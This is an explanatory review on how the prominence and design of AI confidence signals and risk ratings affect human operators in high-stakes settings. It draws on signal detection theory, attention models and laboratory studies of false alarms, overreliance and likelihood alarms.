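# How the Display of AI Confidence and Risk Ratings Affects Human Operators in High-Stakes Decisions

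## What confidence signals are and how an interface can show them

A confidence signal is anything in an interface that indicates how likely an AI system's output is to be right. Examples include a percentage beside a suggested diagnosis, a "low confidence" label, a shaded band around a forecast, and a hedge in the wording of an answer. The operator is the person who sees the AI's output and makes or approves the decision. Radiologists, nurses, pilots, security staff and military analysts use software that shows such signals, or could, and some of their mistakes injure or kill people. Designers choose how noticeable a signal is, and missing one can be dangerous. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) and The Baltimore Banner describe a case from October 2025 in which school safety staff in Maryland cancelled an AI gun alert within two minutes. A principal who had enlarged the image noticed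 the cancellation only after police had drawn guns on a student with a bag of crisps.

### Confidence is not the same as risk

Many systems also give each case a risk classification, such as "high risk". The label describes how dangerous the case is, and a system can assign it on good evidence or on very little.

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between risk and confidence with CRASH, a web tool for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, the tool estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that interval is high. The paper contrasts it with an interval of 8.1% to 89.1%. A patient with the same 59% estimate and this wider interval would still count as high risk, but confidence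 would be low because the data behind the model would be too limited to rule out a risk as low as 8.1%.

A single red badge reading "HIGH" would look identical for both patients. Some operators will take the red to mean that the danger is great, others that the system is sure of it. If the colour faded as confidence fell, the second patient's badge would turn amber, which usually stands for moderate danger. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes hospital software in which red marks a fatal or life-threatening drug interaction, orange one that could cause serious injury, and yellow one that calls for monitoring. Those colours rank severity but do not show how certain the warning is.

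A badge also doesn't show how close a case came to the cut-off. Riley and colleagues describe a person who would choose a biopsy if their risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The model's standard equation gives a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over the model's uncertainty gives 4.7%, which changes the advice from biopsy to no biopsy.

US intelligence agencies have a rule against a similar confusion. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), distinguishes the likelihood of an event ("likely" means 55% to 80%) from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. It bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence.

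People can misread a signal even when it shows only confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about mock-ups of a medical conversation. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between these readings during the interview. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she did not need to. With only eight participants, all aged 16 to 29, the study cannot show how common each reading is, and trained operators may do better, but the readings lead to quite different behaviour. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to establish what their confidence values mean before deciding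 how to present them.

A signal's form is separate from its meaning. *U-Lens* (2026) groups earlier designs as numerical, graphical or verbal. The mock-ups by Warren and colleagues included a high or low label, a percentage, a label with a dropdown for more detail, and a change in the chatbot's wording, such as "I can't confirm this information".

### What makes a signal prominent

Prominence is how hard a signal is to miss, and its most familiar components are size, colour and sound. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, built two versions of an industrial alarm. The loud version filled the reading with yellow and played a chime. The quiet version drew a yellow outline and made no sound. It appeared when an eye tracker suggested that the person already expected the alarm. Loud alarms work through reflexes, because people notice light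 and motion at the edge of their vision and hear a chime wherever they are looking. The same reflexes pull them away from other work, which is sometimes more urgent.

An interface can show a warning on the image or reading that the operator is judging, next to it, or on another screen, and the position itself affects how the operator responds. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, found that people had particular difficulty ignoring worthless warnings when the display merged the warning with the information they were judging.

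An interface can also show the AI's view either before or after the operator has formed their own. Li, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify the city in a photograph, showed them the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, then let them revise. Experimenters favour this sequence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and found that 20 used a step-by-step procedure and 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both). A gun alert or a cardiac alarm usually reaches an operator who has not yet formed a view, so results from the step-by-step experiments may not apply to such alerts.

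An interruptive alert stops the task until the operator responds, but a signal can be easy to see without stopping anything. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes a prompt for anaesthetists at the University of California, San Francisco. Its designers put a coloured notice at the side of the screen and required no response, because a pop-up might have appeared during an emergency. The paper contrasts this "active" notice with a "passive" one that a clinician might have to scroll through the record to find. Each scroll, hover or click needed to reach a signal makes it less prominent, because some operators will never take that step.

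These choices can be combined into a range of designs, the most forceful of which is the hard stop. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* distinguishes hard stops that demand a click from those that remove an option outright, such as by taking a laboratory test off the ordering menu. The kidney transplant software used weaker pop-ups, which appeared only when a rule excluded a drug or called for a different dose, and physicians could continue without responding.

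An inline badge, a small label or coloured mark beside the AI's output, is less prominent still but visible without any action. A tooltip appears only when the operator points at something, and a details panel opens only on a click. Operators may not open a log or attached record until after the decision, if at all. Metadata placement is the general term for putting a signal somewhere the operator must look for it, such as a tooltip, panel or record. A designer can also leave the signal out.

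The same content can be shown at different points on this range. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) presented advice to prescribe a standard heart failure drug both as an interruptive alert at the moment of ordering and as a line in the sidebar of the patient's record. Such comparisons are the most informative about prominence because the advice stays the same while its presentation changes.

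### How often the signal is right

A prominent confidence signal can help only if it is reliable. Li and colleagues distinguish accuracy, a system's record over a whole set of tasks, from confidence, an estimate made in advance for one task. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the system is right. If a well-calibrated system marks a hundred outputs "80%", about eighty of them are correct. Li and colleagues varied calibration by giving every participant an AI that was right 70% of the time but whose stated confidence averaged below, at or above 70%, depending on the group.

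Good calibration does not guarantee a useful signal. A system that is right 70% of the time and shows "70%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't help the operator choose which answers to doubt.

For systems that flag danger, it also matters a great deal how rare the danger is. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous. A false alarm is an alert with no real event, and a miss is a real event with no alert. Suppose a system screens 1,000 cases and 20 are dangerous, a base rate of 2%. It flags 18 of the 20 dangerous cases and 49 of the 980 safe ones.

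| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system catches 90% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags only 5% of the safe ones, which sounds impressive. Yet just 18 of its 67 flags are true, or about 27%. This share is the positive predictive value, and it follows from three numbers:

Positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

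= (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 0.27

The figure is low mostly because the base rate is low. If 200 of the 1,000 cases were dangerous, the same system would flag 180 of them along with 40 safe ones, and 82% of its flags would be correct.

Overall accuracy hides how often the flags are wrong. The system sorts 949 of the 1,000 cases correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully print "95% accurate" beside every flag, even though nearly three in four flags are false. A system that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. The calibrated confidence for an average flag is 27%.

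Some of the 18 true flags may also be of little use. Herdt and colleagues distinguish false alarms from nuisance alarms, which can be correct but add nothing, for instance because the operator had already seen the problem coming.

### Compliance, reliance and overreliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting as an alert advises. Reliance here means taking the absence of an alert to mean that all is well. An operator who complied with every flag in the example would act on 67 cases, 49 of them needlessly. One who relied fully on the absence of flags would miss two dangerous cases. People can do either without the other. For example, a doctor might check every flag sceptically but never recheck an unflagged scan.

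Research on AI advice uses "reliance" differently from alarm research. Raees and Papangelis use it to mean adopting what the AI recommends, so a nurse who acts on a sepsis warning has "relied" on the AI. Alarm researchers would say the nurse has "complied", and they use "reliance" for how people respond when no warning appears. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for that behavior.

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, but experimenters measure it differently. Raees and Papangelis define it as accepting incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one, so someone who starts with the same mistake as the AI and keeps it is not counted. This narrower measure isolates the harm the advice did, but it works only when people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Rates from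 the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

### Loud or quiet?

The 67 flags in the example could appear as pop-ups, as badges or as entries in a panel that opens on a click. Hospitals have had trouble with both intrusive and unobtrusive alerts. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* notes that clinicians fail to see high-risk alerts that are not intrusive. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports that the volume and false-positive rate of pop-ups had disrupted clinicians' work and caused alert fatigue, which made them less responsive to alerts in general.

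Pop-ups would probably draw more attention to the 18 dangerous cases, and equally to the 49 safe ones. An operator who can quickly check a flag against other evidence loses a little time on each false one. An operator who cannot check, or has no time to, must either act on the 49 false flags or start discounting flags, including the true ones. A quiet display avoids these interruptions, but the operator may overlook some of the 18 dangerous cases. Neither display flags the two cases the system missed, though an operator used to pop-ups might search unflagged cases less carefully. Which display produces fewer errors should therefore depend on the positive predictive value, the operator's means of checking, and what people do when the system raises no flag. Which produces less harm also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

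## What theories of detection and attention predict

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether an event is real when the evidence is unclear. A designer can use it to calculate how much a flag should change an operator's decision. Theories of attention and warnings address whether the operator notices the flag at all.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy describes a walker on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps and sees a faint outline. The theory assumes that the walker's brain combines the clues into one number, the strength of the evidence. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies, so an empty street sometimes produces stronger evidence than an occupied one. The walker concludes that someone is there whenever the number exceeds a cut-off, called the decision criterion.

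Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is how well the evidence separates the two situations. It is the distance between the average evidence with an event and the average without one, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means guessing. Researchers estimate it from two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations. The system in the 1,000-case example has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so its d′ is about 2.9. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

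The best criterion depends on how rare the event is and how costly each mistake is:

Best criterion = odds against an event × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The result is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence must be in a dangerous case than in a safe one before the operator should act. The rarity of a danger and the harm from missing it often have opposite effects on this ratio. Landy points out that the rarity of bombs is a reason for a baggage screener to demand strong evidence, while the disaster of missing one is a reason to accept weak evidence. In the example there are 980 safe cases and 20 dangerous ones, so the odds against danger are 49 to 1. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 49 ÷ 50, or 0.98, and the operator should act whenever the evidence leans even slightly towards danger. People seem to be bad at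 this, and Landy notes that they choose poor criteria when one kind of event is much more common than the other.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI advice should measure the criterion separately, because it can change while accuracy stays the same. Two interfaces could lead to the same number of errors, but one could produce mostly misses and the other mostly false alarms, which affect patients differently.

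### How a flag should move the criterion

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed that people who work with an alerting system use two criteria, a lower one after an alert and a higher one when there is no alert. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe this "contingent criterion" model as the usual account of how people use yes-or-no aids. The best value for each criterion comes from the same formula, with the odds updated for what the system reported.

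| | Odds against danger | Best criterion if a miss costs 50 times a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system reports | 49 to 1 | 0.98 |
| After a flag (49 safe, 18 dangerous) | 2.7 to 1 | 0.054 |
| After silence (931 safe, 2 dangerous) | 466 to 1 | 9.3 |

After a flag, the operator should act unless their own evidence is over 18 times as likely in a safe case as in a dangerous one. After silence, they should act only if that evidence is over 9.5 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, note that the right gap between these two criteria depends only on the quality of the aid, not on the operator's skill or the costs of errors. In the example, a flag divides the odds against danger by 18 and silence multiplies them by 9.5, so the criteria should differ by a factor of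 171.

How much would an operator gain by following this advice? Suppose the operator has a d′ of 2 and draws on evidence independent of the system's. *Online Supplement 1*, a technical appendix on aided detection, has formulas for the resulting hit and false alarm rates. With the costs above, they give these averages:

| | Misses, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 3.1 | 158 |
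| Operator who obeys every flag and every silence | 2 | 49 |
| Operator who uses the two best criteria | 1.2 | 49 |

The ideal operator rejects about 16 of the 49 false flags, raises about 16 false alarms on unflagged cases, and catches nearly half of the dangerous cases the system missed.

Gains like this are easily lost. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best sensitivity (d′) that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together. If both have a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the person's d′ is 1, the pair can reach only 1.08 with an aid of 0.5, and 2.06 with an aid of 2. So when one is much more sensitive than the other, the weaker one adds almost nothing. Giving it too much weight, by trusting a poor aid or overruling a good one, makes the pair perform worse than the better one alone.

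Both mistakes are common. Meyer and Kuchar reviewed earlier experiments and found that people give too little weight to valid aids and too much to worthless ones. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to the two least efficient of seven strategies for using the aid. Bartlett and McCarley also warn against assuming that people really adjust a criterion, because someone who settled every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin would also appear to lower their criterion after an alert. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. People came close to ideal performance with the 60% aid, because their habit of discounting advice suited it, and fell furthest short with the better aids.

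The system also has a criterion, which its designers set. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alert and the person as one detection system. They found that the pair does not perform best at the setting that gives the alert its best hit and false alarm rates, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, summarise the practical lesson as a warning against very sensitive alerts, since a person who receives many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts. Their own experiments with student pilots partly conflict with this warning, because the system that produced more false alarms and fewer misses improved accuracy.

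### What a second level adds

A system with only one kind of flag marks near-certain dangers and faint suspicions the same way. Suppose the system in the example divided its 67 flags into two levels.

| | True | False | Positive predictive value | Odds against danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.67 to 1 |
| Low | 6 | 41 | 13% | 6.8 to 1 |
| All flags | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2.7 to 1 |

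Two warning levels show the operator which flagged cases are more likely to be dangerous, although the system is no better at detecting danger. The benefit is clearest when time is short. With one level, an operator who can check only 20 flags and has no other way to choose among them will find about 5 dangerous cases. With two levels, the operator can check the 20 high flags and find 12.

If the operator must act on the flags without checking, the benefit of a second level depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is twice as bad, single-level flags are too weak to act on, so the operator should ignore them and miss all 20 cases. With two levels, the operator should act on the high flags, which reduces the misses to 8 but causes 8 false alarms. If a miss is five times as bad, the operator should act on every single-level flag, but only on the high flags if there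 are two levels. The second level then prevents 41 false alarms and adds 6 misses. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the operator should act on every flag in both systems, so the levels make no difference. A second level helps this operator only when a miss is between about 0.7 and 6.8 times as bad as a false alarm, which are the odds for the two levels.

The likelihood alarm, which has several levels for different probabilities, follows this logic. In one laboratory test, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) found that extra levels reduced false alarms but not misses.

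### Where people look

These calculations assume that the operator has seen the flag. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist known for his work on aviation displays, developed a model of where people look, called SEEV after its four components. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, define them as follows:

- Salience is how much an area stands out.
- Effort is the work needed to reach it from where the person is looking now.
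- Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that the area will show something new.
- Value is the importance of the task multiplied by the relevance of the area to that task.

The components add up, each with its own weight:

Attraction of an area = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Moving a confidence signal into a details panel removes most of its salience and adds effort. Whether operators open the panel then depends on expectancy and value. If it shows "high confidence" 97 times out of 100, operators will learn that opening it rarely gives them new information, and they will probably leave it closed on the three occasions that matter. A details panel should therefore work worst for rare warnings and better for information operators already know they want, such as the reasons behind an odd-looking output.

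Besides eye movements, effort influences when people stop searching, whether they look up information and which decision strategy they choose, according to Wickens's (2014) review, *Effort in Human Factors Performance and Decision Making*. An operator may well rely on a rough memory of how reliable the system usually is, even when the exact figure is one click away.

People can miss even a salient signal. In *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out that design standards stress salience, but that task demands and the surrounding display can still hide a salient alert. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies of unexpected events, such as an aircraft straying onto the runway. Pilots missed about 32% of these events. When the events occurred outside the window, pilots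 missed 50% of the first ones in an experiment and 23% of later ones, which suggests that expectancy strongly affects detection.

Some of the simulators had a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the planned route as a path. Pilots using it missed 55% of highly surprising events outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without it. The compelling display had apparently drawn their attention away from a danger elsewhere. A prominent AI rating could likewise draw operators' attention away from whatever the AI does not rate.

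Wickens and colleagues then used an extended version of SEEV to predict the miss rates in six conditions. The predictions correlated at 0.73 with the observed rates, and each was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. This result is encouraging, but the test was not severe, because the researchers chose the six conditions and set one of the model's assumptions to fit the data. The model is more useful for spotting bad layouts than for predicting an exact miss rate.

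An alert must also draw the operator away from the current task. In the experiments that Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria reviewed, people stayed with their current task about 60% of the time when they could have switched. A subtle alert may therefore fail to make them switch, but a salient one may draw them away from more important work. In one study with four competing tasks, people favoured a salient, easy task over one that they rated as more interesting and more important.

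### Close together or apart

Position also affects what people do with a signal after they see it. Wickens (1990), in *The Integration of Complex Information from Auditory and Visual Channels Under Stress*, sets out the proximity compatibility principle. Under this principle, a display should group information that the operator must combine and separate information that the operator must judge independently. Information can be grouped by sharing a colour or being part of the same object, as well as by position.

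Wickens describes experiments with a display that warned pilots of a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Giving the relevant indicators a common colour made them easier to combine, but moving them closer together did not. Irrelevant items nearby made every task harder. Merging the readings into one shape helped people judge the risk of a stall but made each reading harder to check. Giving each dimension of the shape its own colour largely solved that problem. A badge that merges risk and confidence could also make each rating harder to check, and giving each its own colour might help.

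An AI's mark on a scan puts its opinion on the tissue that the radiologist is examining. According to the principle, this should make it easier for the radiologist to combine the AI's opinion with their own, and harder to read the scan as if the mark were not there. Meyer (2001) found that people struggled to ignore worthless warnings that were merged with the display, which fits the second prediction. Whether the mark should be on the scan therefore depends on whether the radiologist is supposed to combine the opinions or provide an independent check.

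### From noticing to acting

Wogalter and colleagues developed a model of warnings that covers the later steps, mainly for labels on consumer products. *Using C-HIP to Understand NWS WEA Warning Response* (English, 2016) applies it to tornado alerts on phones. In the model, a warning passes from a source through a channel to a receiver. Receivers must notice the warning, attend to it long enough to take it in, understand it, find it believable or change their mind, and feel motivated to comply before they act. Their motivation depends on whether the drawbacks of complying seem smaller than those of ignoring the warning. People can also return from any stage to an earlier one, for example by rereading a message they doubt.

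Prominence mainly affects the first stage, noticing. Suppose that 50% of operators notice a low-confidence label, 80% of those understand it, 70% of those believe it and 90% of those are willing to act. Then about 25% of operators will act on the label. If a larger label raises the first figure to 95%, about 48% will act, and even if every operator noticed it, only 50.4% would. To raise the share further, the designer would have to improve the wording or the system's track record, or give operators more time to check.

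Some prominent designs also affect later stages. An interruptive alert that requires a written reason for ignoring it takes more effort to ignore, which changes motivation. A red banner may also affect belief, if operators assume that its designers would not have used red for a trivial matter. Neither effect makes the warning more accurate, and prominence does not correct misunderstandings. The chatbot user who thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer would presumably have checked even less if the number had been displayed in larger type.

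### When prominence should reduce errors

Together, these theories predict that a more prominent signal is more likely to affect the decision. Whether prominence helps or harms should therefore depend on whether using the signal reduces errors or adds them.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) contains a formula that makes this exact for a simple case, in which a person decides alone, sees the AI's answer and may then switch. Rearranged, it gives the change in the person's accuracy:

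Change = (1 − H) × A × R − H × (1 − A) × W

H is the person's accuracy when working alone, and A is the AI's. R is how often the person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and their own is wrong. W is how often they accept the AI's answer when it is wrong and their own is right. The formula assumes the person and the AI make mistakes independently.

If a person is right 70% of the time and accepts half of the AI's contrary answers, whether right or wrong, an AI that is right 80% of the time raises their accuracy by 5 percentage points, and an AI that is right 60% of the time lowers it by 5. If a bolder display makes the person accept 90% of contrary answers, both the gain and the loss grow to 9 points. When people cannot tell good advice from bad, a more prominent display increases the effect of the difference in accuracy between them and the AI.

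A good confidence signal can change that, because it raises R and lowers W. Suppose the 60% AI shows its confidence, and the person then accepts 80% of its correct contrary answers and only 20% of its wrong ones. The loss of 9 points becomes a gain of about 9, even though the AI is still less accurate than the person. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls an AI's ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones "metacognitive sensitivity". Its model predicts that a less accurate AI with more of this ability can help people more than a more accurate AI with less, and an experiment with perceptual judgments confirmed the prediction.

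Displaying advice prominently can therefore have the opposite effect from displaying its confidence signal prominently. A prominent recommendation with its confidence hidden in a panel encourages people to accept the advice whether it is right or wrong. Displaying an informative confidence signal just as prominently should make them more selective. An uninformative signal, such as the same "70%" beside every answer, may only make the advice look more scientific.

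Inconspicuous alerts create a further danger, because an operator who overlooks a flag may believe that the system raised none and so apply the high criterion suited to unflagged cases. In the earlier example, an operator who sees the flag catches 99% of the flagged dangerous cases. An operator with no system would catch 84% of them, and one who wrongly believes there was no flag would catch only 45%. A flag that people overlook can therefore be worse than no system. Much of the harm would disappear if the interface clearly showed that the operator had not yet looked, so that an unopened panel was not mistaken for an all-clear.

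### What the theories leave out

Most of these predictions describe ideal behaviour under simple conditions. Meyer sorts the influences on people's responses to warnings into normative, task and operator factors, and detection theory mostly covers the normative ones. Meyer and Kuchar list the assumptions behind their calculations, several of which do not hold in real workplaces.

The calculations above assume that events are independent over time, so they leave out habituation. Operators get used to alerts, and within days they may click reflexively on a pop-up that worked well at first. If more prominent alerts speed up habituation, an hour-long trial will overstate their benefit.

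They also assume that an error is as bad for the operator as for the organisation, and that an alert doesn't change how bad it is. Neither assumption holds when operators can be blamed. A nurse who wrongly ignores a flag may face much harsher questions than one who misses an unflagged case, especially if the flag was impossible to overlook. If fear of blame makes missing a flagged case feel four times as bad to the operator in the example, the best criterion after a flag, from the operator's point of view, falls from 0.054 to 0.014. The operator then acts on about 43 of the 49 false flags instead of 33, and catches about 0.1 more dangerous cases.

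Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure how much of a decision is the operator's own by the share of uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the system's output is known. The score is 1 if the operator ignores the system and 0 if the operator always obeys it. The ideal operator in the example scores about 0.49 before fear of blame is taken into account. When a system is far better than its user, the score should be close to 0, even if the user formally makes the decision. An investigator or a court may divide the blame very differently from what the score would suggest.

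Another assumption is that an alert leaves the operator's own evidence unchanged, but Meyer and Kuchar report that people may examine a case more carefully after an alert. In one early experiment, participants given a highly valid cue seemed to pay less attention to the sound they were supposed to detect, although the sound alone was still a better guide than the cue. An operator who stops examining unflagged cases cannot catch what the system missed. But an aid that does not improve accuracy may still be worth having if it saves effort and frees a tired operator for other work.

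Finally, the calculations treat the operator's evidence as independent of the system's. A radiologist and an AI that read the same blurred scan tend to make the same mistakes, so the AI's agreement should reassure the radiologist less than the formulas imply.

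## Laboratory experiments on alarms that are sometimes wrong

Most alarms for rare dangers are false, partly because engineers usually set them to go off on weak evidence. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how people respond to such alarms, mostly by giving students a simulated cockpit or control panel to operate while they do another task. Operators of AI systems that flag rare dangers also have to respond to alarms that are mostly false.

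### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or less frequent response to alarms after many false ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made it a research topic with his 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*, which argued that false alarms reduce a warning system's credibility. Two experiments from 1995 are the usual evidence that false alarms also affect behaviour. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, the experiments found that when fewer than half of the alarms are true, people tend to respond more slowly (Getty, Swets and colleagues) or ignore alarms completely (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton).

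Bliss and colleagues also described probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the same share of alarms as they believe are true. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays*, give the example of an operator who knows that 80% of alarms are true and responds to about four in five. This is a poor strategy when the operator cannot tell which alarms are false. Responding to a random 80% of them is the right choice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while responding to all of them is right 80% of the time. Matching makes more sense if the operator has some other clue to which alarms are false.

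Some people respond to every alarm or to none. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 10% of participants did so, and these participants explained that it left them the most attention for their main task. The proportion depends heavily on how often the alarm is true. In an experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when half of the alarms were true, and 90% did when nine in ten were true. When fewer than four in ten were true, many more participants ignored nearly all of them. The flags in the 1,000-case example, 27% of which are true, fall in that range. People who respond to every alarm also act on the false ones, so a very reliable alarm replaces the cry-wolf effect with some overreliance.

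### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

In theory, operators' compliance with alerts should depend only on how often alerts are true, and their reliance on silence only on how often silence is right. Researchers tested this by building aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), four groups flew simulated drones while monitoring the health of the aircraft's systems. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses.

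Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that misses reduced only operators' reliance on the alarm's silence, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. A likely reason is that false alarms are easier to notice. Each one interrupts the operator, who then finds nothing wrong, while a miss may go unnoticed unless the operator is checking the raw data. Wickens and Colcombe note that people's dependence on an aid may vary with how obvious its errors are. After a run of false alarms, an operator may decide that the whole system is poor and stop trusting its silence too.

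Misses have a different effect, because an operator who doesn't trust the alarm's silence has to keep watching the raw data and so neglects other work. Wickens and Colcombe saw this in their student pilots, who steered with a joystick while an alert signaled aircraft on a collision course. The standard alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the other. Steering error was about 11% lower in the experiment with fewer misses, apparently because the pilots could look away from the traffic display for longer.

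The gain in accuracy was large, with a d′ of 3.4 instead of 1.9, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain it. The result does not contradict the cry-wolf effect, because about 70% of the alerts were still true. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying the result to systems that detect very rare events, where well under half of the alerts may be true.

### The 70% threshold

An aid is usually thought to make people perform worse if it is less than about 70% reliable. This estimate comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. They fitted a line to 35 comparisons from 20 studies, relating an aid's reliability to the gain or loss in performance compared with having no aid. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70. Below that point, people did worse with the aid because they kept depending on it when they should have ignored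 it. Wickens and Colcombe, citing the same review and an earlier experiment, put the threshold at around 75%.

An aid's value depends on how well the person does alone, so an average over many tasks cannot be a threshold for each of them. An aid that is right 70% of the time would greatly help people who could only guess, for example. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to reject faulty products by judging the length of bars on a screen. They set the difficulty so that an unaided person would be right about 80% of the time, then gave half the students an aid that was right 90% of the time and the other half one that was right 70% of the time. The students used the better aid too little, and trusted it about as much as their own judgment. They also used the worse aid, although they would have done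 better to ignore it. Feedback after each decision increased use of the better aid but did not stop people using the worse one.

Later evidence is consistent with a threshold near 70% but does not establish that exact figure. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved people's judgments, but a 60% reliable aid did not.

Researchers sometimes use "reliability" to mean the share of all cases that an aid gets right and sometimes, as Clark and Bustamante do, to mean the positive predictive value, which is the share of its flags that are true. The system in the 1,000-case example is 95% reliable in the first sense and 27% reliable in the second. A designer who required 70% of flags to be true would reject most systems that look for rare dangers, including some that would prevent many errors. The review supports the looser conclusion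 that a poor aid can be worse than none.

### Alarms that show how likely they are to be true

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a possible remedy in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants had a tracking task and, as a second task, judged whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system judged the same numbers. Its ordinary alarm was either on or off. Its likelihood alarm had four states, conveyed by colour or a synthesised voice. Two were alerts of different strength, and the other two were all-clears of different certainty.

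Automated monitoring improved performance on both tasks. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention and combine the system's judgment with their own, without necessarily adding to their mental load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the alarm's extra levels did not improve tracking, but they helped with the number task when tracking was difficult. The extra levels had about the same effect whether people saw or heard the alarm. The experiment had only four participants, so it showed that likelihood alarms could help, but not how large or dependable the benefit was.

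Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, ran a larger test. Thirty students steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a second screen, 90 degrees to their right, showed engine alarms. Each half-hour session had 100 alarms, 18 of them true. In one session every alarm was a yellow circle with the word "WARNING" and a low tone. In the other, 16 of the alarms were a red circle with the word "DANGER" and a higher tone, and 14 of those 16 were true. Only 4 of the 84 yellow alarms were true. The response rates imply these averages:

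| | One level of alert | Two levels of alert |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms answered, out of 18 | 10 (56%) | 14 (80%) |
| False alarms answered, out of 82 | 44 (54%) | 22 (27%) |

The second level reduced both kinds of error. Responses to true alarms improved most when the flying was hardest. Bustamante (2005), in *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, reports that students also did better overall at the engine-monitoring task with the likelihood alarm.

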